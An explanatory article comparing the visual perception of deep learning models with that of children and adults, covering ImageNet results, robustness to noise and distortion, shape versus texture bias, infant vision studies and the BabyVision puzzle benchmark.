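# Deep Learning Compared with Children: Simple Perception, Language Comprehension and the Pace of Progress

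## What is deep learning, and how can it be compared with a child?

Deep learning is a method of making software by training. To teach a program to tell a cat from a dog, engineers feed many examples to a neural network, a program full of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers until its answers improve, rather than writing down rules. Such networks now write software and prove theorems, but small children have done better on some much simpler tasks, such as finding the odd shape in a row. It is hard to establish how much better, because "better" can mean several things and a careless test can create a difference or hide one.

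### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). A common choice for f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For an image, the bottom layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the top layer might give one score for each category of object. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs that determine the machine's output for each input. A typical network of their time had hundreds of millions of weights.

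Before training, the weights give useless answers. The computer runs a few examples through the network and calculates the error, a number for how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. This quantity is the gradient, and each weight moves a small step against it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

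Suppose a unit has one input of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so its output is 1, but the right answer is 3. If the error is half the squared difference, it is 2, and the gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9 and the output to 1.8, and the error falls to 0.72. In networks with many layers, backpropagation finds the gradient for weights far from the output by applying the chain rule of calculus from the top layer down. Training repeats the cycle over many small batches until the average error stops falling. Engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training.

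In an image network trained like this, the lowest layer usually learns to respond to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and higher layers to parts of objects and whole objects, without anyone designing these features. Training is called supervised when people supply the right answers, as in the cat and dog example. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data, because the network has to predict a part of the data that the computer has hidden or that comes later.

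The terms "convolutional network" and "transformer" describe how a network is wired, while "language model" describes the task it learns. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply at every position, so the network can recognize a pattern learned in one corner anywhere in the image. A transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. At each layer it calculates how strongly every piece should influence every other, which lets distant pieces affect each other directly. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and today it is almost always a transformer.

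A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Its vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares people with 20 such models, distinguishes two families. Autoregressive models pass the encoded image and the question to a language model, which writes an answer. Dual encoders turn the image and each candidate text into numbers separately, then pick the text that best matches the image, so the question doesn't affect how they encode the image. Most models that people now use to answer questions about images are autoregressive.

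### From ImageNet to Moravec's observation

Deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition through the annual challenge run on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong. In 2012 a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, while the next best team had 26.2%. Two years later the winning error rate was 6.7%.

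*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) also describes an early attempt to give people the same test. One person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 new ones at about one a minute. This person's error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for the 2014 winning network on the same images. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller sample. The first person and the network made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of the person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% from not knowing that a category was on the list. Of the network's errors, 21% involved very small or thin objects, which never caused the person's errors, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters.

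By 2022, the best models could label photographs about as well as the best human labeller. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five review every remaining mistake of a large model. They concluded that nearly half were not mistakes, often because a photograph had more than one correct label. On the corrected labels, two models scored 97.8% and 98.6%, while the best human labeller scored 97.4%. The human did slightly better on objects, as opposed to living things, by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of one or two images in a sample of 1,000.

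The ImageNet test rewards knowledge of dog breeds, so no three-year-old could have taken it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar point in 1988. He observed that computers reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests with comparative ease, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, because natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning only recently, so the older skills are highly refined and feel effortless. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the pattern reflects which problems researchers have thought worth working on, and that it cannot predict what will turn out to be hard. ImageNet partly supports him, because computers acquired a perceptual skill within a decade once researchers trained deep networks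 on large labelled collections of images. Yet Moravec's description still partly held in January 2026, when most leading models scored below three-year-olds on the simple visual puzzles of *BabyVision* (2026).

### Three meanings of "weaker than a child"

A claim that a model is weaker than a child may be about accuracy, robustness or data efficiency. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when both take the same test. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up on images unlike those in training. Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

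A neural network can be more accurate than people at a visual task but less robust when the pictures change. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline or only open ones. The network was right 99.95% of the time, and people 88.39%. The researchers then tested the network on altered pictures without further training. It still did well with curved outlines, but its accuracy dropped almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, whereas people who saw white lines instead of black scored 90.52%.

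One learner can be more accurate than another but less data-efficient. In an invented example, a toy maker designs ten cartoon animals. A four-year-old looks at three pictures of each, 30 in all, and then names 90 out of 100 new pictures correctly. A network that starts from random weights trains on 20,000 labelled pictures and names 97 of the same 100 correctly. But if it trains on only the child's 30 pictures, it names just 20, and it needs 8,000 to match the child's 90. Counting only pictures of these animals, the child is over 250 times as data-efficient. These results don't measure robustness, which could be tested by smudging the pictures and having both name them again.

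Before seeing the 30 pictures, the child had spent four years looking at things, and researchers disagree about how much this matters to the comparison. Ayzenberg and Behrmann, in *Development of visual object recognition*, a review of research on infants, note that networks often need millions of training examples to recognise objects robustly, and they take this as a sign that networks lack the developmental mechanisms of human beings. Funke and colleagues are more cautious. In one of their tests, a network learned all of 23 abstract shape puzzles from 28,000 examples each, but with 1,000 examples it did worse on puzzles about whether shapes were the same than on puzzles about where they lay. People grasp the rules from a few examples. The team nevertheless calls the comparison unfair, because people come to the puzzles with vision that is already trained, and human vision starting from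 nothing might struggle with them too. Anyone measuring data efficiency therefore has to state whether they are counting only the examples of the new task or all earlier experience as well. A network's earlier experience can also be large, and this one had already been trained on ImageNet.

### What a child brings to the test

Some of the child's advantage appears very early. Newborns can tell simple shapes apart, and by three months infants can sort familiar animals such as cats and dogs by silhouette alone, as Ayzenberg and Behrmann report. To test this, researchers show an infant one kind of picture until the infant loses interest, then measure whether the infant looks longer at a new kind. This can show that an infant notices a difference, but not how the brain represents the objects.

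In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds who lay awake in an MRI machine. They scanned 65 of the infants again at nine months. The infants saw pictures from 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, food, towels and shopping carts, with three pictures in each category. The pictures grew on the screen to hold the infants' attention. After discarding scans with too much movement, the team had usable data from 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months.

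For each of the 36 pictures, the scanner recorded a pattern of activity across visual cortex, and the team correlated these patterns between infants to measure how similar they were. If the cortex groups things by category, two different cats should produce more similar patterns than a cat and a towel. They did in the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. The effect remained after the team allowed for the objects' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The division between animate and inanimate things was also present, though faint. Its correlation with the brain patterns was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

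The category structure in this region at two months consists of small but consistent differences between average correlations, and it does not mean that a baby knows what a shopping cart is. The correlations between one infant's patterns and another's ranged from −1 to 1, but after the team averaged them over many pairs of infants, they all lay within 0.01 of zero. A neighbouring region on the side of the brain, which responds to objects in adults, had no category structure at either infant age. Infants do not show the animate–inanimate division in their looking until about ten months. In the press summary *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*, Henry describes the infants as "categorising the objects they saw", which is a stronger claim than the scans support.

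O'Doherty and colleagues also ran the 36 pictures through AlexNet networks. The infants' patterns resembled those of a trained network more than those of an untrained one, whether or not the training had used labels. So a learner can extract the kind of features found in the infant brain from images alone. The study doesn't show whether the infants learned these features during two months of blurry vision or were born with a cortex that already separates categories. The answer matters for data efficiency, since evolution may have supplied part of what a network has to get from training data.

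### What makes a comparison fair

Published reports often omit details that readers need to judge the scores. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on tests of visual question answering and found that 52 gave no human score. One report stated a time limit for its human participants, and one stated the screen resolution. To find out how much such details matter, the team tested people on 960 two-choice questions under four conditions.

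| Time the image stayed on screen | When the question appeared | Mean human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after the image | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as the person wanted | Before and after the image | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who only glimpsed the image and weren't told the question in advance, while six beat people who knew the question and took their time. Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard because it comes closest to how models take such tests. A child who hears the question only after the picture has gone is at the same disadvantage as people in the first condition, though the study's participants were not children.

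Image resolution can favour either people or models. On one set of questions about tiny details in large photographs, people in this study never averaged above 60.6%, although the published human score was 98.95%. Participants could not enlarge the image, and some details may have been too small to see. Models can lose detail as well. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Every image was resized to 512 by 512 pixels, which could blur a thin line in a larger picture.

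The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If p is the score and c the chance level, then (p − c)/(1 − c) measures how far the score is from chance (0) to perfect (1). A score of 60% becomes 0.20 on a two-option test and 0.47 on a four-option test. When Kang and colleagues restored the original options to 192 of their questions, the accuracy of people who knew the question and took their time fell from 73.6% to 57.8%. Corrected for chance, their score fell only from 0.47 to about 0.44. Most of the apparent drop came from the lower odds of guessing correctly, so a child's score on a two-picture test should be compared with a model's score on a four-picture test only after both are corrected for chance.

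Children, unlike models, get bored, and a child who stops paying attention gets questions wrong that he or she could have got right. The tests that Tan and colleagues used therefore adapt to the child and leave out questions that are far too easy or too hard. Percentages correct then can't be compared directly, because a strong child who has faced hard questions may have the same percentage as a weaker child who has faced easy ones. Instead, the researchers estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the simplest version of this method, the probability of a correct answer is e^(θ−δ)/(1 + e^(θ−δ)), so a child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The full version adds a floor for guessing. From these estimates the researchers calculated how the children would have done on every question,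 and compared that with how the models did.

A model's performance depends partly on the prompt, the wording of its instructions. In trials before the main study, Tan and colleagues found that richer prompts helped larger models and often hurt smaller ones, and that asking models with fewer than four billion weights to reason step by step often made them less accurate. They settled on one short prompt for nearly all models. They also ran each model at least ten times per question and shuffled the options, so that a tendency to answer "A" would not be mistaken for knowledge. Using a single prompt treats the models alike, but it may underestimate those that would do better with a different one.

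Tools also affect the comparison, because a model that is allowed to run code can crop a picture, enlarge it or measure a line to the pixel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposed framework for testing AI systems, calls for giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Its reference group is adults with at least an upper secondary education. It is often impossible to give small children the same instructions as a model, so the practical course is to report the model's scores with and without tools separately.

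The choice of test items can also determine the result. In an earlier experiment, researchers cropped photographs step by step until people could no longer name the object. At the last step, human recognition fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of computer programs fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that the programs lacked features critical to human recognition. But people had determined where the cropping stopped. When Funke and colleagues let a network determine it instead, the network's recognition fell by 0.99, which showed that the network had a sharp drop too, but at different crops.

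Finally, test items can leak into training data. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 ImageNet test photographs, 1.6% of the total, in the training set. Removing the copies and retraining a large model lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 97.8% to 97.4%. That is only mildly reassuring, because every copy had a different label in the training set from the one in the test. Web pages used for training may include a published puzzle and its answer, so a high score could reflect memory. The usual defence is to keep some test items unpublished, or to write new ones after the model has been trained.

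## Can children still recognise distorted objects better than vision models?

Networks label clear photographs of everyday objects at least as accurately as adults do, and much more accurately than small children. Children have done better than networks when researchers add noise to the picture, move parts of it around or erase pieces of the outline. That advantage depends on how much training the network has had, and little of it remains against models with the largest training sets. But equal accuracy doesn't mean that a model recognises objects as a child does, because the two may fail on different pictures, or one may rely on an object's outline and the other on its surface.

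### Noise and displaced outlines

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with nine adults and five neural networks. Each child played a character, such as a spy or a safari guide, to keep them interested. A photograph appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of random noise to prevent after-images. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a knife or a clock, with no time limit. Random guesses would be correct 6.25% of the time.

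The team turned the photographs grey and distorted them in one of two ways. For 48 children, they changed 0%, 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels to pure black or white. Another 46 children saw "eidolon" distortions, which displace small parts of the image so that outlines become wavy and eventually disappear. These also had four levels, starting with no distortion. The remaining 52 children took a different test, which set shape against texture.

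The networks VGG-19 and ResNeXt were trained on the 1.3 million images of standard ImageNet. BiT-M was trained on 14 million images, SWSL on 940 million and SWAG on 3.6 billion. Except for VGG-19, which has an older and simpler design, each was the most robust network of its type for its training set size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Observer | Clear (noise test) | 10% noise | 20% noise | 35% noise | Clear (eidolon test) | Weak eidolon | Medium eidolon | Strong eidolon |
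|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 71 | 56 | 58 | 31 | 77 | 64 | 55 | 29 |
| Ages 7–9 | 91 | 71 | 66 | 45 | 91 | 86 | 70 | 43 |
| Ages 10–12 | 93 | 72 | 66 | 46 | 94 | 87 | 71 | 45 |
| Ages 13–15 | 94 | 78 | 73 | 51 | 96 | 88 | 79 | 53 |
| Adults | 96 | 84 | 72 | 53 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 55 |
| VGG-19 | 98 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 96 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| ResNeXt | 99 | 70 | 29 | 8 | 99 | 90 | 50 | 26 |
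| BiT-M | 99 | 90 | 79 | 59 | 100 | 89 | 50 | 18 |
| SWSL | 100 | 90 | 71 | 48 | 100 | 91 | 61 | 18 |
| SWAG | 100 | 98 | 96 | 76 | 100 | 95 | 69 | 23 |

Even the youngest children clearly beat both ImageNet networks under heavy noise. But ResNeXt did better than the four- to six-year-olds under light noise and weak eidolon distortion, and about as well as they did at the two stronger eidolon levels. Huber and colleagues' general conclusion that children of this age outperform networks trained on ImageNet is therefore a little too broad.

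The networks with more training data reversed the result for noise. With a fifth of the pixels changed, SWAG was right 96% of the time and adults 72%. But under strong eidolon distortion, children aged seven to nine beat every network, including the one trained on 3.6 billion images. Averaged over the two stronger levels of both distortions, SWAG scores 66% and 13- to 15-year-olds 64%, because SWAG's large advantage on noise offsets its large disadvantage on eidolon distortion.

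Each network was tested on only 80 pictures at each level, so its scores are uncertain. Huber and colleagues' published 95% confidence intervals are about half as wide as their own formula gives. For the youngest children under the heaviest noise, for example, the formula gives 31% plus or minus 5 points, but the published margin is 2.4 points. With the wider margins, the seven- to nine-year-olds still have a clear lead under strong eidolon distortion, but the youngest group no longer clearly beats SWAG there.

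The youngest children also made many mistakes on clear pictures. They recognised only 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but recognised aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did. Huber and colleagues infer that children of this age still lack some categories, but recognise objects in the categories they have almost as robustly as adults do. The results support this better for moderate distortion than for severe distortion. With 20% noise, the youngest children's accuracy was 82% of their accuracy on clear pictures, compared with 75% for adults. With 35% noise, the figures were 43% and 55%, and the difference was larger still under strong eidolon distortion.

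The team used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which gave people an advantage. The networks benefited from the brief display, because their processing has no such limit.

Small children also struggle with some kinds of distortion. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, researchers showed 4- to 12-year-olds and adults two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to two shades. Adults who have seen the original photograph can't help recognising the two-tone version. Children younger than seven to nine did not benefit from seeing the original, even immediately beforehand. When asked to find a hat, many four- and five-year-olds picked a hat-shaped patch in the wrong place. Children of that age seem to rely on outlines that are present in the image, and knowing what the picture shows does not yet help them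 fill in missing ones.

### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues tested still younger children in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, published in *Science Advances* in July 2025. Three- to five-year-olds had to identify objects from outlines flashed for as little as 100 milliseconds, with a mask of visual clutter before and after. Some outlines were complete, some were distorted and some had pieces deleted. Children as young as three succeeded at the fastest speed, even when the outlines were distorted or incomplete.

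Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) gave more detail in an earlier conference version of the study, *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*. They tested 128 children, each with one type of outline and a choice of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance with every type of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds did so at every speed with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with perturbed contours and at 250 with deleted ones. Children thus seem able to recognise complete outlines quickly at three, but the evidence that they can do so with damaged outlines at that age is less consistent than the later paper's summary suggests. Such fast recognition is less surprising given Watson's (2025) finding that five- and six-year-olds can tell above chance what kind of scene a photograph shows after only 32 milliseconds.

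Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave the networks considerable help. For each pair of objects, such as an aeroplane and a car, they trained a simple classifier on the output of the network's second-to-last layer to tell photographs of the two apart, then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier and between 5 and 300 training photographs, and compared the best result with the children's.

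The networks still generally did worse than children, matching only the youngest, and only when images were shown at the fastest speeds or had contours deleted. One group of networks was modelled on features of the brain's visual system and trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images chosen to reflect the things people talk about and encounter, or on a version of it with altered textures. Some of these were recurrent, which means that activity passes through the same layers repeatedly. Recurrence and the more varied pictures both helped. The other group was a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, both designed for high accuracy. ConvNeXt had over three times as many weights as the recurrent network and was trained on 14 million images, but did no better.

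In the 2025 paper, the models that matched the children had received more examples of objects than a child could experience. Temple University, where Ayzenberg works, said the same in a statement about the models that did better than the children. For scale, Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has seen between 11 and 85 million images. The preschoolers outperformed networks with ordinary training, but not every network, and their most durable advantage was that they needed fewer examples to learn.

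### Objects in fragments

If a drawing of a pan loses most of its outline, people can still join up the remaining pieces, an ability called contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability in 50 adults and 1,038 networks. The researchers replaced each object's contour with small dots or short line segments and varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fits without overlap. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 12 categories, so random guesses would be right 8.3% of the time.

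People were right half the time when they saw only 35% of the fragments. On the curve fitted to their results, each doubling of the fragments added about 20 percentage points to accuracy. For networks with no extra training on such pictures, a doubling added about three points, and most stayed close to chance. When the team trained a simple classifier on top of each network with 120 fragmented pictures, a doubling added about six points. The networks with this training did roughly as well as people with the fewest fragments but fell far behind as more of the object appeared.

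Training set size explained most of the difference in accuracy between networks (correlation 0.81). Computation per image mattered less (0.33), and architecture mattered little. Only networks trained on about five billion images approached human accuracy. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without any extra training and was by far the best of the models tested that way.

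No children took part in this experiment, so it can't show whether a four-year-old would beat GPT-4o on fragmented objects. Together with the other results, though, it makes it hard to argue that children are generally more accurate. With enough training data, networks matched or exceeded adults on noisy images and came close to them on fragmented ones. Strong eidolon distortion is the exception, but that evidence comes from networks from 2022 or earlier. The newest models are much more capable than GPT-4o and may well have closed this gap too, but the 2026 studies described below did not ask children and current vision-language models to name the same distorted objects.

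### Do people and models fail on the same pictures?

Two observers who both get 80 pictures out of 100 right need not fail on the same 20. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Error consistency measures how far they exceed this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

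If these two observers agree on 80% of the pictures, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. If they agree on 72%, κ is about 0.13. A κ of 0 means that knowing one observer's errors does not help predict the other's.

On noisy pictures, Huber and colleagues found a mean error consistency (κ) of 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. Five-year-olds and adults tend to misidentify the same noisy pictures, while networks fail on different ones. Consistency between people also rose as the noise increased. On clear pictures, consistency between people and networks was no better than chance, but clear pictures cause too few errors to reveal much about how an observer works.

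*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) re-examined the pictures and answers from a larger set of experiments with adults. The researchers objected to comparing distortions by their technical settings, since a given amount of blur may be much harder for people than an equally high setting for contrast. Instead, they graded 65 conditions by how much human performance dropped. They converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), subtracted the average for clear pictures from the average for distorted ones, and divided by the spread among people on clear pictures. For example, if people average 95% on clear pictures and 75% on blurred ones, the converted values are 2.94 and 1.10, and with a spread of 0.5 the blur scores −3.7. The researchers then excluded conditions in which people were merely guessing, because agreement between guessers is uninformative.

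CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on images paired with text, erred most like people under both moderate and severe distortion. Among the other models, convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and for heavy blur and heavy noise the consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero.

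Xu and colleagues also looked at which wrong answer each observer gave, since two people may both mistake a blurred bear for a dog. Several models came close to the level of agreement among people under moderate distortion, but none did overall. Only four people saw each condition, so the human level is a rough estimate, but the gap appeared across many distortions.

More recent models differ from people in which image distortions they can identify. *DistortBench* (2026) asks people and vision-language models to name the distortion in a picture, not the object. The majority answer of three people was correct for 100% of pictures with Gaussian blur and 83.3% of pictures that noise-removal software had smoothed too much. Models averaged 26.2% on the over-smoothed pictures. People did poorly with excessive colour saturation (25.0%) and white noise (37.5%), so the test doesn't show a general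 human advantage. It is also weak evidence about object recognition, because someone can identify a dog without being able to name what is wrong with the photograph.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares how a decade of models described scenes in undistorted photographs. Models built on large language models missed, misidentified and invented fewer objects than their predecessors, and understood the scenes better. Only errors of location remained significant. Models sometimes based a description on different regions of the image from those that people used. Errors have become rarer, but there is still good reason to expect them in different places from a person's, which makes a model's failures harder to foresee than a child's.

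### Shape and texture

One explanation for the unusual errors is that networks have relied on different evidence than people do. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Adults call this a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to call it an elephant, and neither answer is wrong. Shape bias is the share of answers matching the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

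Networks probably rely on texture because it works well enough on ordinary photographs. A patch of grey, wrinkled skin identifies most elephants, so a network can reduce its training error without learning the animal's outline. If noise covers the skin, the network loses the evidence it depends on, while a person can still see the outline. Training on pictures with artificially altered textures raised shape bias, and the 2019 study linked this to better robustness.

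In the test that Huber and colleagues gave to 52 children, shape bias was 88% at ages four to six and rose to 97% in adults. VGG-19 had a shape bias of 8% and ResNeXt 26%. Networks trained on more data had a higher shape bias, 57% for BiT-M and 56% for SWSL, but still fell short of small children. The published figures for SWAG, 45% shape and 65% texture, add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint, but neither suggests that SWAG relied on shape more than BiT-M did. SWAG was by far the best network on noisy pictures, so a model can become very robust to noise without acquiring a child's preference for shape.

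Lonnqvist and colleagues found a closer link between training data and human-like strategy when they tested people and networks on fragmented pictures. People did much better when the fragments were short line segments, which show the direction of a contour, than when they were dots. Networks also did better with segments, but by a smaller margin, which grew with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.59). In a sample of 50 networks, those with a larger advantage for segments were also more robust to other kinds of image damage. Small networks trained on fragmented pictures acquired more shape bias than a network trained on altered textures, though their performance on full-colour images fell slightly.

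These correlations suggest that a network can learn to join up contours from data, without a special mechanism in its design, but they don't show that children learn it the same way. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* compared infants aged 6 to 12 months with several networks, including one trained on video from infants' head cameras. A model based on the shape's "skeleton", the branching line through its middle, described the infants' perception best. Infants of this age have little experience of objects, yet they already seem to represent overall shape in a way the networks did not.

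### Imitating an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast and almost no colour, whereas networks normally train on sharp pictures from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether poor early vision might lead a learner to rely more on shape when recognising objects. They used measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 to degrade the training pictures, which gradually became clearer during training. In one version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life.

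The method alters a picture in three ways. For sharpness, it applies a blur that shrinks as simulated eyesight improves. For colour, it mixes the original with a grey copy:

picture at age t = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × original

S is the colour sensitivity at that age, from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. For contrast, the method splits the picture into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deletes those that are too weak for a person of that age to detect. With P the strength of the strongest pattern, C the contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1 and t the age in months, it deletes every pattern weaker than

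P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

The team chose the constants β and λ, which determine how strict the cut-off is at birth and how quickly it relaxes.

Lu and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the 1.5 million pictures of ecoset. With ordinary training, it had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of clear test pictures correctly. A version of the new method tuned for accuracy raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape reached 0.90, within the human range. Similar gains appeared with other training sets and eight other architectures.

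Contrast mattered most, although earlier attempts had concentrated on blur. In a separate comparison, training with developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, close to the 0.85 for all three changes together, while blur alone gave 0.41. The researchers' explanation is that the strong patterns in a picture tend to carry an object's overall structure, while the weak ones carry texture. The network's shape bias was weaker when it received the same kinds of degraded picture in random order, so the benefit did not come merely from more varied training data.

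The training also made the balanced network more robust. Lu and colleagues tested it on pictures with 16 kinds of damage, including noise, snow and heavy compression. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures of poor technical quality. As blur increased, its accuracy fell about as fast as people's did. The training also raised accuracy from 11% to 39% under one kind of adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to a picture to mislead a network.

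A high score on the cat-and-elephant test does not by itself prove that a network perceives shape as people do. A network trained on altered textures did well on that test but named only 14% of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, a set of natural scenes arranged so that their parts form a large shape. The shape-tuned network named 36%, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, GPT-4o 15% and the ordinary network 9%. Even 36% is low for something that people do easily. The vision-language models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores do not represent the current state of the art.

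The method changes what a network relies on much more than how much data it needs. Simulating 25 years at two months per pass takes 150 passes through 1.5 million labelled pictures. The method does show that texture bias is not inherent in convolutional networks and can be removed without billions of images or a new architecture.

In two studies from 2026, the type of training also affected how closely a network resembled people. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet pictures into a few broad groups instead of 1,000 categories. Networks trained with as few as eight groups matched human judgements of object similarity better than CLIP and DINOv3, two widely used models trained on much more data. Most of the groupings came from already trained networks, but groupings made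 by hand gave similar results.

Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, recorded brain activity through the scalp while 8-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults looked at pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. They then tested whether pictures that produced similar activity in the brain also did so in vision models. CLIP already matched the 8-year-olds significantly, while models trained on images alone matched mainly the older groups. The study was small, with 16 eight-year-olds and 48 pictures. Its results fit Xu and colleagues' finding that CLIP is among the models whose errors are most like people's, but neither study can show whether this is due to the language in CLIP's training or to some other feature of how it learns.

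## How do models score on visual puzzles that children can solve?

Children can spot the odd shape in a row, follow a string through a tangle to the right kite and count the bricks in a tower, all without much vocabulary or knowledge. In January 2026, leading vision-language models did very badly on a test of puzzles like these. By July, the best of them got about nine in ten right on the same test, using code to help examine the pictures. That test no longer clearly separates the best models from people, but models still make elementary mistakes on some newer tests.

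### The BabyVision puzzles

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) assembled 388 puzzles into a benchmark called BabyVision. They first picked about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standardised tests of visual development. They then searched the internet for similar pictures, found about 4,000 candidates, and discarded those that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each remaining picture. Two experts then checked each question, and the team kept it only if both agreed on the answer and the reasoning.

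The puzzles fall into 22 types, which Chen and colleagues group into four families. Fine-grained discrimination means noticing small differences, such as finding the one figure in a grid that differs from its neighbours. Visual tracking means following a line or path. Spatial perception includes tasks such as counting stacked blocks when some are hidden behind others. Visual pattern recognition means working out a rule, such as a quarter turn at each step, and choosing the picture that comes next.

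In one tracking puzzle, the solver follows tangled lines from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to find which of three coloured bins each goes into. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched the newspaper to the right bin but switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. In a discrimination puzzle, the solver picks which of four pieces fills a hole in a hexagonal pattern. Most people would simply see which outline fits, but Gemini described the pieces in words, noting a "shoulder" on one and a narrow neck on another, and chose the wrong piece.

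About a third of the questions are multiple choice. The other 253 need a short answer such as a number, so guessing adds little to a model's score. If every multiple-choice question had four options, a model that guessed on those and got the rest wrong would score about 9%.

### The scores in January 2026

Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the full test and averaged 94.1%. Chen and colleagues ran each model repeatedly at its highest reasoning setting and averaged the scores. They used another language model to check each answer against the correct one, and its grades fully agreed with those of human graders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the adults and three of the models.

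| Family of puzzles | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Visual tracking | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Visual pattern recognition | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

Gemini's scores for discrimination and spatial perception are swapped here from the way Chen and colleagues print them, because only the swapped scores fit its results on the individual puzzle types.

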